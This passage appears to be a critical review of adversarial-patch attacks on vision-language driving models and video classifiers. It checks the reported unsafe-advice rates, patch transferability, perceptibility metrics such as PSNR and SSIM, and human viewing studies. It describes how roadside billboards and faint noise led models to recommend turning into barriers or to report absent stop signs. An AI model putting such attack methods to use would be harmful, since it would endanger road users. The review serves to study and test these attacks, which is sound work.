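All three models gave unsafe advice more often on the highway than at the crosswalk, yet their highway descriptions stayed closer to the clean ones and mentioned the critical object more often. The attack is therefore stronger on the highway when measured by the advice but weaker when measured by the descriptions. LeapVAD shows the largest gap, as its rate of unsafe advice is 13 percentage points higher on the highway while its sentence similarity rises from 0.58 to 0.67.

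The order of the models also depends on the measure.

| Measure | Most affected | Middle | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
| Unsafe advice, highway | LeapVAD | Dolphins | OmniDrive |
| Unsafe advice at 10 to 25 metres | OmniDrive | Dolphins | LeapVAD |
| Longest run, highway | LeapVAD | Dolphins | OmniDrive |
| Fewer mentions of the pedestrian | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
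| Fewer mentions of the barrier | Dolphins | LeapVAD | OmniDrive |
| BLEU-4 and similarity, both scenes | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |

The combined rates of unsafe advice, 76.0%, 75.0% and 73.5%, differ too little to matter, given reported margins of 2.4 to 3.1 points. The models' order by BLEU-4 and similarity may partly reflect how they write, since Dolphins produces a free narrative and OmniDrive uses the same structure for every scene. The study gives no scores for two clean descriptions of the same scene, so a similarity of 0.49 could be a larger drop for one model than for another.

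### Mentioning the barrier and turning towards it

On the highway, LeapVAD gave the unsafe advice in 81.7% of frames and mentioned the barrier in 52.1%. In the remaining 18.3% of frames, it did not recommend the turn. Even if it mentioned the barrier in every one of those, another 33.8% of frames must contain both the mention and the unsafe advice. In general,

smallest possible overlap = unsafe advice + mentions − 100%

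or zero, if the result is negative. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of the two rates.

| Scene and model | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, Dolphins | 0% | 21.2% |
| Crosswalk, OmniDrive | 6.6% | 34.8% |
| Crosswalk, LeapVAD | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Highway, Dolphins | 27.1% | 47.9% |
| Highway, OmniDrive | 33.9% | 58.3% |
| Highway, LeapVAD | 33.8% | 52.1% |

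LeapVAD therefore mentioned the barrier in at least 41% of its unsafe highway answers (33.8/81.7). The crosswalk figures for Dolphins, however, are consistent with the model never mentioning the pedestrian when it gave unsafe advice.

This calculation assumes that the two rates cover the same frames, which fits the study's formulas, since both average over all frames of all trials. It also assumes that every keyword match is correct, although "concrete" could refer to the road surface and "crossing" to the crosswalk itself. Each percentage point of such false matches lowers the smallest possible overlap by one point, so only a large number of them would remove the overlap on the highway.

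Making a model better at naming objects would therefore not be enough to prevent the unsafe advice. But these answers should be easier to catch than the rest, because software could compare the description with the advice and flag a right turn when the description mentions a barrier on the right. This check wouldn't work if the model never mentioned the barrier.

### Runs that do not fit the road

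A car at 85 km/h covers 11.8 metres in half a second, so an 80-metre approach sampled every half second gives about seven frames. The average longest run was higher than that for both models, at 7.8 frames for LeapVAD and 7.4 for Dolphins.

The 8 to 12 frames per trial mentioned earlier are enough for such runs but do not fit the distances. The average longest run cannot exceed the average number of unsafe frames in a trial, so LeapVAD's highway trials must have averaged at least 9.5 frames (7.8/0.817). At the stated speed and interval, that many frames cover about 100 metres. Its crosswalk trials needed at least 10.4 frames, which cover about 39 metres instead of 30. The recordings may have started earlier, or the frames may have been closer together. If the frames were closer together, the errors were shorter than Fernandez and colleagues report (three seconds or more).

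The reported unsafe-advice rates of 76% to 82% also appear to conflict with the reported distances. Fernandez and colleagues write that all systems failed at 30 metres or more, apparently meaning that the attacks failed there. If so, the rate could not have been much above 43%, because at most three of the seven highway frames fall within the last 30 metres.

The paper concludes that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack, but it does not test one. With Dolphins, the attack succeeded for at least five frames in a row in 80% of trials, so a five-frame rule would have blocked it in the other 20%.

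The long runs also suggest that the models' advice did not steer the car, because a car that followed the advice to turn right would have reached the barrier long before the eighth unsafe answer. The study describes its tests as closed-loop, which normally means that the model's output controls the car and so changes what the camera sees next, but it reports no collisions or lane departures. It measures how often the advice would be dangerous if the car followed it.

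### No ordinary billboard for comparison

The baseline of 3.8% to 6.3% comes from driving without a patch. The study has no run with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place. The panel is unlikely to work by blocking the view, because it covers neither the pedestrian nor the barrier. But any unusual, brightly coloured panel might have an effect of its own.

A control patch is especially important here, partly because the attack patch takes up so few pixels in the model's input. At ten metres from the crosswalk, it covers 5% to 7% of the picture's width, which is 17 to 24 pixels after Dolphins shrinks the input to 336 pixels across. By the same proportions, the highway billboard would be about five pixels wide when it first comes into view, yet a run of 7.4 frames requires the attack to succeed from almost the first frame.

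The search for the crosswalk patch starts from random noise. The patch consists of about 786,000 colour values, and the search tries only about 3,000 random directions in which to change them, so the final patch may still have much in common with the starting noise. Testing that noise on its own would show what the search added.

*Off the Rails* shows how misleading a success rate can be without such a control. In its patch test on recorded drives, the attacker had full access to four driving planners and put the patch on a nearby vehicle. The table compares an optimised patch with one of random texture.

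| Planner | Success, random | Success, optimised | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random | Collisions, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8% | 68.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55.2% | 61.2% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.8% | 50.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.8% | 52.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Against GTRS-Aug, the random patch had nearly as high a success rate as the optimised one, but only the optimised patch caused more collisions. The study seems to count any drop in the driving score as a success. That would explain how the random patch mentioned earlier had a 100% success rate but caused no extra collisions, since it lowered the planner's score by only 0.01%.

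Fernandez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the model must recommend one particular action. A random billboard would probably not produce that recommendation in three quarters of frames. A test in the same simulator supports this. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches on the road to make a car stop. The driving system TCP stopped the car for the optimised patch but not for a patch of random noise, and three repetitions gave the same result. However, TCP is not a language model, and the attackers had full access to its vision model.

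### Patches moved from one model to another

It is unclear whether Fernandez and colleagues made a separate patch for each model. When describing the search, they mention queries only to Dolphins, but elsewhere they refer to the models in the plural. If they used Dolphins alone, the results for OmniDrive and LeapVAD show how well a patch made for Dolphins transfers, and comparing the three models would be unfair to Dolphins.

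*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), a related study by the same team, uses the same scenes and targets as before. The team made one patch for each model and scene, then tested each patch on all three models in five trials. Each cell gives the rate of unsafe advice at the crosswalk, then on the highway.

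| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0%, 78.3% | 58.3%, 61.7% | 62.1%, 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7%, 64.2% | 84.4%, 85.7% | 68.5%, 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2%, 68.1% | 72.1%, 74.3% | 71.7%, 73.9% |

An attacker who does not know which model a car uses would still succeed in 58% to 74% of frames. The baseline is again driving without a patch, so an ordinary billboard could account for part of this rate. If any colourful panel disturbed all three models, the patches would appear to transfer well even when their optimised patterns had no effect on other models.

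To compare the models, the transfer study divides each result by the patch's success on the model it was made for:

transfer rate = success on the other model / success on the patch's own model

For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, this gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, at the crosswalk and 74.3/73.9, also 1.01, on the highway. The study reports 0.85 and 0.87, which match division by OmniDrive's result with its own patch (72.1/84.4 and 74.3/85.7), so it probably used the wrong denominator.

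The correction changes one of the study's main findings, which is based on each model's average transfer rate for the two patches made for the other models. In the study, Dolphins appears most exposed to these patches at the crosswalk, with an average of 0.820, compared with 0.814 for LeapVAD and 0.810 for OmniDrive. With the correct value, OmniDrive is most exposed, at 0.886. Its highway average rises from 0.828 to 0.897, also the highest of the three.

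Even the corrected ratio does not measure how often a model gives unsafe advice. At the crosswalk, patches made for other models succeeded in an average of 65.3% of frames against LeapVAD, 65.2% against OmniDrive and 63.5% against Dolphins. Dolphins is the least exposed by this simpler measure, but a two-point difference between models is not reliable with five trials per cell.

The same study adds to the uncertainty by also reporting success rates of 82.3%, 89.1% and 78.5% for the three models with their own crosswalk patches, where the table above has 76.0%, 84.4% and 71.7%. Fernandez and colleagues call the higher rates frame-level and the lower ones scenario-level, but they define success only by counting frames. The lower rates cannot be the percentage of trials that succeeded, because five trials could only give multiples of 20%.

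The two studies also rank the models differently. In the first, LeapVAD had the highest rate of unsafe advice on the highway (81.7%) and OmniDrive the lowest (75.6%). In the second, which made a patch for each model, OmniDrive had the highest rate (85.7%) and LeapVAD the lowest (73.9%). If the first study made its patches on Dolphins alone, that would explain OmniDrive's lower rate there, but not LeapVAD's higher one, because the second study's Dolphins patch achieved only 65.4% on LeapVAD. Rerunning the search from a different random start might change the results as much as changing the model does.

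### Do the models' designs explain the differences?

Both studies attribute the differences to the models' designs. In Dolphins, the language model draws on the visual features through cross-attention. OmniDrive uses a small network to convert them into input for its language model. LeapVAD identifies critical objects before it selects an action.

Such explanations are hard to test with only three models. The models differ in their vision encoder, language model, output format and method of combining images and text, and any of these could cause a difference in their results. Testing one explanation would require two versions of the same model that differ only in the relevant component.

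In the first study, Fernandez and colleagues use OmniDrive's small connecting network to explain opposite results. They suggest that the network limits the flow of information and makes the model more robust, to explain why OmniDrive has the most consistent success rates and the lowest total. But OmniDrive also gives unsafe advice in 82% to 91% of frames at distances of 10 to 25 metres, and there they suggest that the same network makes it vulnerable at every distance. They also attribute LeapVAD's long runs to its memory of earlier examples, but did not test it without that memory.

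The transfer study's more specific hypothesis is that OmniDrive's different vision encoder gives it some protection. The study groups Dolphins and LeapVAD together as models with CLIP-based encoders and reports that patches transfer best between them, but that ranking depends on the two miscalculated values. The corrected transfer rate at the crosswalk, averaged over both directions, is 0.91 between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, 0.86 between LeapVAD and Dolphins, and 0.75 between OmniDrive and Dolphins. The order is the same on the highway, so patches transfer best between two models that the study places in different groups.

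### A stop sign that is not there

The driving models in these studies are small and specialised. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) excluded the driving model Dolphins from their tests because they considered it too closely fitted to its training scenes. They instead attacked large general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, using 992 still images from real drives. They tried to make the models report a stop sign where there was none.

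The altered region covers 1% of the picture, and no pixel value changes by more than 16 out of 255, so what Guo and colleagues call a patch is better described as faint noise in a small area. They built it by image-image matching with three CLIP encoders, without access to the models under attack.

GPT-4o scored how similar each answer was to the target description from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The success rate was 40.3% on GPT-4o, 37.2% on Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. All four rates were zero on the clean pictures. GPT-4o also chose where to put the altered region and drew the target picture, so the same model helped create the attack, was tested against it and judged the results.

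The study has no random-noise control, but it tested eight other attack methods with a region of about the same size and the same limit on pixel changes. The one based on the original 2023 image-image matching succeeded on 1.7% of pictures with GPT-4o, so the place and size of the region cannot explain the 40.3% success rate. In a test on 100 pictures, raising the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 64 increased the success rate on GPT-4o only from 36% to 41%, so the faintness of the changes did not limit the attack much.

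Guo and colleagues also asked the models what the car should do next, with braking as one of the options. They report success rates of 37.4% for GPT-4o and 33.4% for Llama, and write that a success requires the model to act explicitly because of the stop sign. But they instruct the judge to give 0.7 to 0.9 to an answer that mentions a stop sign in a traffic context, even if it does not say that the vehicle stopped, and the threshold for success is 0.7. The rate may therefore include answers that mention the sign but recommend something other than braking. LeapVAD's results on the highway show why mentioning the sign and acting on it should be counted separately.

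### From the simulator to the road

Guo and colleagues printed their patches and photographed them in ten real scenes. Across four models, the digital versions succeeded in 15 of 40 cases and the printed ones in 8. With GPT-4o, successes fell from five to two. Forty cases are few, and they share the same ten scenes, but successes fell by about half, so digital results may not carry over to print.

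Fernandez and colleagues argue that weaknesses found in simulation carry over reliably to physical systems. During the search, they shifted the picture by up to five pixels, varied its brightness by up to 10% and changed its contrast slightly. These changes cover little of what happens to a real billboard. Rain, glare and dirt can change its colours, a lorry can block it, and a camera may record it poorly at night. Fernandez and colleagues name tests with physical displays on a closed course as future work.

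Lighting can make a patch fail even inside the simulator. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached their patches. A patch made without allowing for lighting, colour and resolution failed to stop the car, and they eventually switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch. *DeepBillboard* (2018), an early test of printed roadside billboards against models that predict a steering angle, found that the effect of one billboard was more than four times as large at dusk as in cloudy weather.

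A patch that works in one photograph has been shown to work from only one distance and angle. Guo and colleagues allowed for rotation, scaling and shifts when they made the printed patches, but they did not film them from an approaching vehicle. Their method also makes a separate patch for each picture, whereas a printed billboard shows the same pattern in every frame. They acknowledge that real systems may combine several cameras and sensors, which they did not test.

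The rest of the car may correct a model's wrong answer. Wong and colleagues also tried to steer cars out of their lanes. Their patches changed the direction predicted by TCP's vision model, but the car stayed on course. TCP compares the prediction with the next point on its GPS route and uses the route if the two differ too much. The car left its lane only when the researchers disabled this rule. The attack failed on NEAT, another driving system, even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns predictions into steering commands. According to their analysis, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Attacks that made the car stop worked on all three systems they tested.

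*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested published attacks that hide a stop sign from an object detector. The best succeeded in more than 70% of cases against the detector alone, but none made the complete simulated driving system run a stop sign at normal speeds. An attack designed for the whole system raised the rate of violations by about 70%, so the other parts of the car do not guarantee protection. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack in which patches on the road made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

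Neither study by Fernandez and colleagues includes such safeguards, so their rates of unsafe advice could overstate the danger to a real car. The rates could also understate it, because one wrong turn at 85 km/h is enough to cause a crash, but a per-frame rate weights that turn the same as any other error.

The closest thing to a road test of Dolphins used two small robot cars on an indoor track. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had Dolphins issue commands such as "Keep going straight", which a second language model converted into wheel speeds and steering angles. They stuck printed patches, made without access to Dolphins, on a stop sign and on a vehicle blocking the way. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 with them.

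The patches and the collisions were physical, and the drop is too large to be due to chance. But unlike the roadside billboards, these patches covered part of the objects the model had to recognise. The study compared them only with an uncovered sign and an uncovered vehicle, not with a control patch, so some of the collisions may have happened because the patches hid what was beneath them.

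## What a human viewer would notice

A patch stuck on a stop sign may hide the sign from a human driver as well as from a model. If it does, the model's mistake is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. Judging an attack therefore requires knowing what people see, which involves four separate questions:

1. Can a viewer see the patch?
2. Does it look suspicious?
3. Does it hide the action?
4. Does it change what the viewer thinks happened?

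A television channel's logo is visible but not suspicious. A white square in the corner of the dishwashing clip looks odd but hides nothing. A grey box over the sink hides the action without suggesting a different one, while billiards footage over half the picture may convince viewers that the clip is about billiards. Whether a patch is visible or suspicious matters only if someone who could raise an alarm, such as a moderator, is watching. But it always matters whether the patch hides the action or suggests a different one, because a model's answer is an error only if people would give a different answer.

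Similarity scores compare the text a model outputs with a target description, so they don't measure what a human viewer would notice in the video. Video quality measures are more relevant because they compare the altered video with the original, and some studies report them as evidence that an attack is hard to see.

### Adding up pixel changes

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 255. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses it in decibels:

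PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the two videos are more alike. Each tenfold increase in MSE lowers PSNR by 10 decibels, and identical videos have an infinite PSNR.

Mean squared error (MSE) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) don't depend on where the changes are. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 14 steps gives an MSE of 14², or 196. Changing 1% of the pixels by 140 steps gives 0.01 × 140², which is also 196. Both have a PSNR of 25.2 decibels, but the first may look like faint grain and the second like a bright sticker.

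The timing of the changes doesn't affect PSNR either. Suppose an attack makes eight of a clip's 16 frames brighter by 10 steps on the 0–255 scale. If these are the first eight frames, the brightness changes once, and if they are every second frame, it flickers throughout. The PSNR is 31.1 decibels in both cases.

*Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) gives two reasons why MSE predicts people's judgements poorly. Shuffling the pixels of both pictures in the same way doesn't change the MSE, and neither does adding the same distortion to a different picture. *Image Thresholding* (2026) also notes that PSNR does not model the structure of an image.

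PSNR is more useful for comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same change. FeatureFool, a full-frame attack by Tang, Xiao and colleagues, blends a pattern into every frame. As they increased its strength on UCF101 clips, the pattern became more visible and PSNR fell from 32.8 to 15.8 decibels, while the share of clips that fooled C3D rose from 27% to 96%.

### Comparing structure, features and motion

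The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two pictures. For windows x and y, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

where μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high if the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually (0.01 × 255)² and (0.03 × 255)². Identical windows score 1. *AudioLift* (2026), which turns a photograph into a talking avatar, uses windows of 7 by 7 pixels and averages them to get one score per frame.

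The table applies the formula to three changes with the same MSE. The windows have an average brightness of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in the textured window and 2 in the smooth one.

| Change | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 10 steps brighter | 100 | 28.1 | 0.995 |
| Random noise on a textured window | 100 | 28.1 | 0.90 |
| Random noise on a smooth window | 100 | 28.1 | 0.40 |

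SSIM penalizes noise more on a plain wall than on grass, where noise is harder to see. But it barely drops when brightness changes uniformly, so a whole frame can flicker by 10 steps and still score about 0.995.

Learned image distances, such as LPIPS, run both pictures through a neural network and compare the resulting features, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. They usually predict perceived similarity better than PSNR does. However, an adversarial patch may also disturb the features of the measuring network, so the distance could be large for reasons unrelated to what people see.

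Video-quality scores such as VMAF, developed by Netflix, combine several measures in a model trained on viewers' ratings. Those viewers mostly rated compressed and rescaled video, so a high score means a clip looks little degraded but does not rule out a strange object in it.

Another measure, temporal inconsistency, is meant to detect flicker. Software estimates how each part of the picture moves between two frames, shifts the pixels of one frame to match, and measures how much the result differs from the other frame.

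| Measure | Small, strong change | Change that flickers |
|---|---|---|
| MSE and PSNR | Diluted over the whole frame | Same score as a steady change of equal size |
| SSIM | Low in a few windows, then averaged with the rest | Ignored if frames are scored one by one |
| Learned image distance | Usually diluted, unless the pattern disturbs the network | Ignored if frames are scored one by one |
| VMAF | Diluted, and unlike the distortions it was trained on | Partly diluted by averaging over time |
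| Temporal inconsistency | Raised if the patch stays still while the scene moves | Raised |

Temporal inconsistency scores also have problems. Tang, Cao and colleagues report them for several patch attacks on UCF101 clips. Untargeted patches of plain colour scored 102.1 against C3D but only 11.9 against I3D, while their own stylised logos scored 3.7 and 4.0 respectively. Motion is hard to estimate inside an area of one colour because nothing shows where a point has moved, so measurement error may account for part of the 102.1. They report no score for unaltered clips, which would also have some inconsistency.

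### The quality scores of a visible patch

Jiang and colleagues use MSE, PSNR and SSIM to support their claim that STDE, which pastes footage from another video into selected frames, is less perceptible than the bullet-comment attack. They tested both attacks against C3D. The third column is calculated from their MSE values.

| Attack | MSE | PSNR from this MSE | Reported PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
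| Bullet comments | 430.3 | 21.8 | 22.74 | 0.864 |
| STDE | 120.2 | 27.3 | 34.04 | 0.978 |

The reported PSNR for STDE is 6.7 decibels higher than its MSE implies. Averaging could explain this. Suppose there are two clips with MSEs of 237.6 and 2.8. Their average is 120.2, which corresponds to 27.3 decibels. But if each clip is converted first, the values are 24.4 and 43.7 decibels, and their average is 34.0. In general,

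average PSNR − PSNR of average MSE = 10 × log₁₀(arithmetic mean of MSE / geometric mean of MSE)

The gap is zero when all the errors are equal and grows as they become more uneven. For STDE, the arithmetic mean would have to be 4.7 times the geometric mean, compared with 1.2 times for the comments. This is plausible because STDE shrinks its patch as far as each clip allows, while the comments have a fixed font size and appear in every frame.

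Averaging PSNR over frames can have the same effect. STDE leaves some frames untouched, and their PSNR is infinite, so software has to leave them out or give them an arbitrary value. If only a tenth of the frames are untouched and the software assigns each of them 100 decibels, a video with an overall MSE of 120.2 averages 34.2 decibels, assuming the error is equal across the other frames. Jiang and colleagues do not state how they averaged.

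Other papers calculate a clip's PSNR in different ways. *AudioLift* averages the decibel values of single frames, while Tang, Xiao and colleagues calculate one MSE for the whole clip. A method from the US telecommunications agency NTIA also adds up the squared errors over the chosen part of the video before converting them to decibels. Streaming Media's *When it Comes to Video Quality Measurements, Average Won't Cut It* gives an example where the choice matters a lot. If 35 seconds of a video have a PSNR of 50 dB and 15 seconds have a PSNR of 20 dB, the mean is a respectable 41 dB. The harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight, is 34.5 dB. Converting the average MSE gives only 25.2 dB.

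Even at 27.3 decibels, a rectangle of someone else's video is a smaller change by PSNR than some noise meant to escape notice. Liu and Lao report a PSNR of about 25.2 decibels for their full-frame noise on still images. This corresponds to an MSE of 196, or a typical change of 14 steps per pixel, close to their limit of 16.

The salient area listed with STDE's quality scores matches that of its untargeted attack on UCF101, which covered 4.06% of the clip. If all the error falls within the patch, the whole-clip MSE of 120.2 becomes about 2,960 there (120.2 / 0.0406). This corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 54 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale and a PSNR of 13.4 decibels.

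SSIM is diluted in the same way. If all windows outside the patch scored 1, those inside would need to average only about 0.46 for an overall score of 0.978. The area covered by the comments can't by itself explain their reported score of 0.864. They cover 6.31% of the clip, so even if every window there scored −1, the lowest possible, and all the others scored 1, the average would be 0.874. Thin, scattered text probably also lowers the scores of many windows that it only touches. A compact block has less edge for its area, so it gets a better SSIM whether or not viewers find it less obtrusive.

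### One altered frame, still and moving

In their 2020 study, described earlier, Hwang and colleagues tested whether people notice full-frame noise added to a single video frame, which is on screen for 33 or 40 milliseconds. They made 48 altered videos from four originals, using four noise strengths and three target models. Fifteen people watched each original and its altered version for three seconds each, in random order with a grey screen in between, and said whether they noticed a difference. They also compared the altered frames with the originals as still pictures, shown for two seconds.

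The viewers spotted the stronger noise easily in the stills but hardly ever in the videos. They reported differences between the original and altered videos even less often than between two identical copies. This comparison is essential because people who expect a difference sometimes report one that isn't there. However, the study is small, with only 60 answers for each combination of noise strength and model, so a true detection rate of 10% could easily appear as 3% or 17%.

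This result probably doesn't extend to patches. The noise changed each pixel by at most 16 steps, while a patch can turn black pixels white. People can see a very brief flash if it is bright enough. If a patch stays in place for the whole clip, viewers also have as much time to notice it as they would in a still picture.

The same viewers easily detected the flickering attack from *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020), which was designed to pass for a change in lighting. The attack adds one colour offset to all pixels of a frame and a different offset to the next frame. Pony et al. also reproduced it in a real scene with an LED bulb.

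They use two measures of visibility. Thickness is the average size of the offset, and roughness is the average change in the offset from one frame to the next, both as percentages of the full range of pixel values. For one clip of a person juggling, they made two attacks that both fooled the classifier I3D:

| Attack | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest offset | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Smoothest offset | 7.45% | 2.20% |

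Pony and colleagues judge the second attack less noticeable, although its offset is 2.5 times as large. PSNR would rank the attacks in the opposite order. If the offsets had a constant size, it would be 30.5 decibels for the first attack and 22.6 for the second. But Pony and colleagues were judging one example of an attack they had made themselves.

These results conflict with one of Jiang and colleagues' arguments for STDE, that placing patches in only some frames makes them less perceptible. Using fewer frames reduces the covered area, but a patch that appears and disappears also adds flicker.

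### Viewers and visible patches

*LocalStyleFool* (2024) presents a rival attack that recolours selected regions of a video, and compares the results with those of STDE and StyleFool, an attack that restyles the whole frame. In an online survey that collected 97 valid questionnaires, participants rated how natural and how consistent the videos looked on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Video | Naturalness | Consistency |
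|---|---|---|
| STDE | 2.32 | 1.91 |
| StyleFool | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| Clean | 3.60 | 3.92 |

STDE has the lowest ratings, although Jiang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.978 for it. It falls furthest below the clean videos on consistency. The study attributes this to conspicuous patches in scattered frames. When viewers compared STDE's videos with LocalStyleFool's, only 16.5% thought the STDE video was real, including those who thought both were. The ratings may be too low for STDE's smaller patches, because it is unclear how many of the videos came from targeted attacks, whose patches cover much more of the picture.

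The result for StyleFool is the reverse of STDE's. Restyling changes pixels across the whole frame, which lowers PSNR, but viewers found it more natural than a patch. *StyleFool* (2022) reports an earlier survey of 160 people, in which 51% gave attacked videos a positive rating for naturalness, compared with 57% for clean ones. The paper argues that it is unfair to use quality metrics to compare such attacks with those that limit the size of the change.

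Tang, Cao and colleagues tested their stylised logos on 100 people, split into two groups. The first group rated the naturalness of clean and attacked clips without knowing which were which, and gave both similar scores. This is fairly good evidence that the logos did not look out of place. But there were only 15 attacked clips, and naturalness ratings do not show whether people noticed the logo.

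The second group saw each clean clip next to its attacked version, knew which was which, and rated how much the attack affected the meaning. They rated over half of the attacked clips "very unaffected". However, people who have just seen the clean dishwashing clip already know what the man is doing, so these ratings don't show whether they could have told from the attacked clip alone, which the fourth question on the list depends on.

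In another test, viewers rated how hard it was to notice an anomalous element, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Logos in a corner scored 4.2 and logos in the centre 2.7. Viewers also rated how much the element disturbed their understanding, with 5 as the worst score. Corner logos were less disruptive, averaging 2.1 against 3.8 for centre logos. The viewers also saw clean clips, but the study does not give the scores for these, so it is unclear how close a corner logo comes to no logo.

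Studies of still images show how much detection depends on the kind of patch. In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), people reported a synthetic patch in 93.63% of pictures with the sticker by Brown and colleagues, in 36.96% of pictures with a disguised patch and in 12.15% of untouched pictures. If the false alarms come from guessing, a simple correction is

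share really noticed = (reports − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms)

This gives 93% for the sticker and 28% for the disguised patch.

The lowest human detection rate comes from *IAP* (2025), whose patches are designed to be nearly invisible. In its test, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw a clean and an attacked picture side by side. They picked out the attacked one in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for another attack. But they could also answer that both pictures looked clean, so the 4.2% reflects how rarely people were confident enough to choose. If they had been forced to choose, guessing alone would have produced 50%, and a higher score would have suggested that they faintly noticed a difference.

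A patch can also look natural by itself but strange in its surroundings. The 114 participants in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) ranked patches by naturalness, and some ranked the study's patches above real images. A realistic picture of a dog may look normal on a T-shirt but would look odd floating above a sink.

### Predicted attention and harmless-looking text

Some studies replace viewers with saliency maps, the same kind of software estimate that defines the salient area of a clip. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) used such maps for still images but also asked people to mark the pictures in which they noticed a patch. Chen, Wei and colleagues, who devised the bullet-comment attack, used only a saliency map. They show one frame in which a white square stands out on the map and comments of the same total area do not, and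 conclude that the comments are relatively inconspicuous at first glance.

One example is little evidence, and the map leaves out much of what affects whether viewers notice the comments. It is based on a single frame, but the comments move, and motion attracts attention. Viewers also tend to read text on a screen, whether or not it stands out from the background. More fundamentally, a map can at best predict where people look. They may look straight at a channel logo without suspicion, or notice a flicker in their peripheral vision.

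Eye tracking would at least measure where viewers look instead of predicting it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used it with 126 people and still images. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device recorded about 60 gaze points a second, and then rated how natural the image looked. With video, the same method could show when viewers first look at a patch and whether they look back at it.

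Chen, Wei and colleagues also claim that comments neither arouse suspicion nor affect people's understanding, because viewers are used to them, but they did not test this on viewers. The claim is plausible for sites where comments normally drift across the picture, but Tang, Cao and colleagues point out that users can often switch comments off. Any that remained on screen would then be a clear sign of tampering.

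The text may reveal the attack, because the paper's formulas use the same machine-written caption for every comment in a clip. Four comments that all read "a man washes dishes in a sink" would look odd even to someone used to comments.

The naturalness ratings give the claim about logos better support, but it too depends on the setting. A logo in the corner is normal in a television recording and less so in security camera footage. Tang, Cao and colleagues also concede that a fixed logo may be more noticeable when the scene behind it moves.

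### A viewing test for all four questions

A test could use five versions of each clip, all with the same length and resolution:

| Version | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Clean clip | False alarms, and how often people misjudge the action anyway |
| Attacked clip | The effect of the actual patch |
| Plain grey patch, same size and place | The effect of hiding part of the picture |
| Unoptimised noise patch, same size and place | The effect of any strange pattern |
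| Ordinary logo or comment, same size and place | How suspicious a familiar overlay looks |

Each viewer should see only one version of a given clip, because the clean version would give away the action. After the first clip, the viewer should first describe what happened and then answer an open question, such as "Was anything unusual about this video?" Only this first answer comes from someone who isn't yet looking for a patch, so a reliable measure of suspicion requires many viewers, not just many clips. *IAP* attributes some of its false alarms to suspicion that built up over repeated comparisons.

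For later clips, viewers only name the action. If they are right for 95% of clean clips and 70% of clips with a grey patch, the grey patch hides the action in about a quarter of cases. If they name the attacker's target action more often with the adversarial patch than with the grey one, the adversarial patch's content has changed what they think happened.

Visibility comes last. The experimenter explains that some clips contain an alteration, shows a clean and an attacked version of a new clip in random order, and asks which one was altered. Viewers have to choose. If they see the patch in a share s of trials and guess in the rest, they will be right in s + (1 − s)/2 of all trials, so

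s = 2 × share correct − 1

With 60% correct answers, viewers saw the patch in about 20% of trials. Reliably detecting a 55% rate of correct answers takes about 800 independent answers, far more than the 60 per condition in the one-frame study. Repeating the task with an ordinary logo in place of the patch would show whether the attack is easier to see than a familiar overlay.

Studies of still images offer useful safeguards. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a colour-vision test and a check that participants understand the task. *SCOOTER* (2025), a later version of the same framework, includes six attention checks among 106 pictures and excludes anyone who fails at least two. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) balanced its trials so that guessing, or favouring one answer, would be correct 50% of the time.

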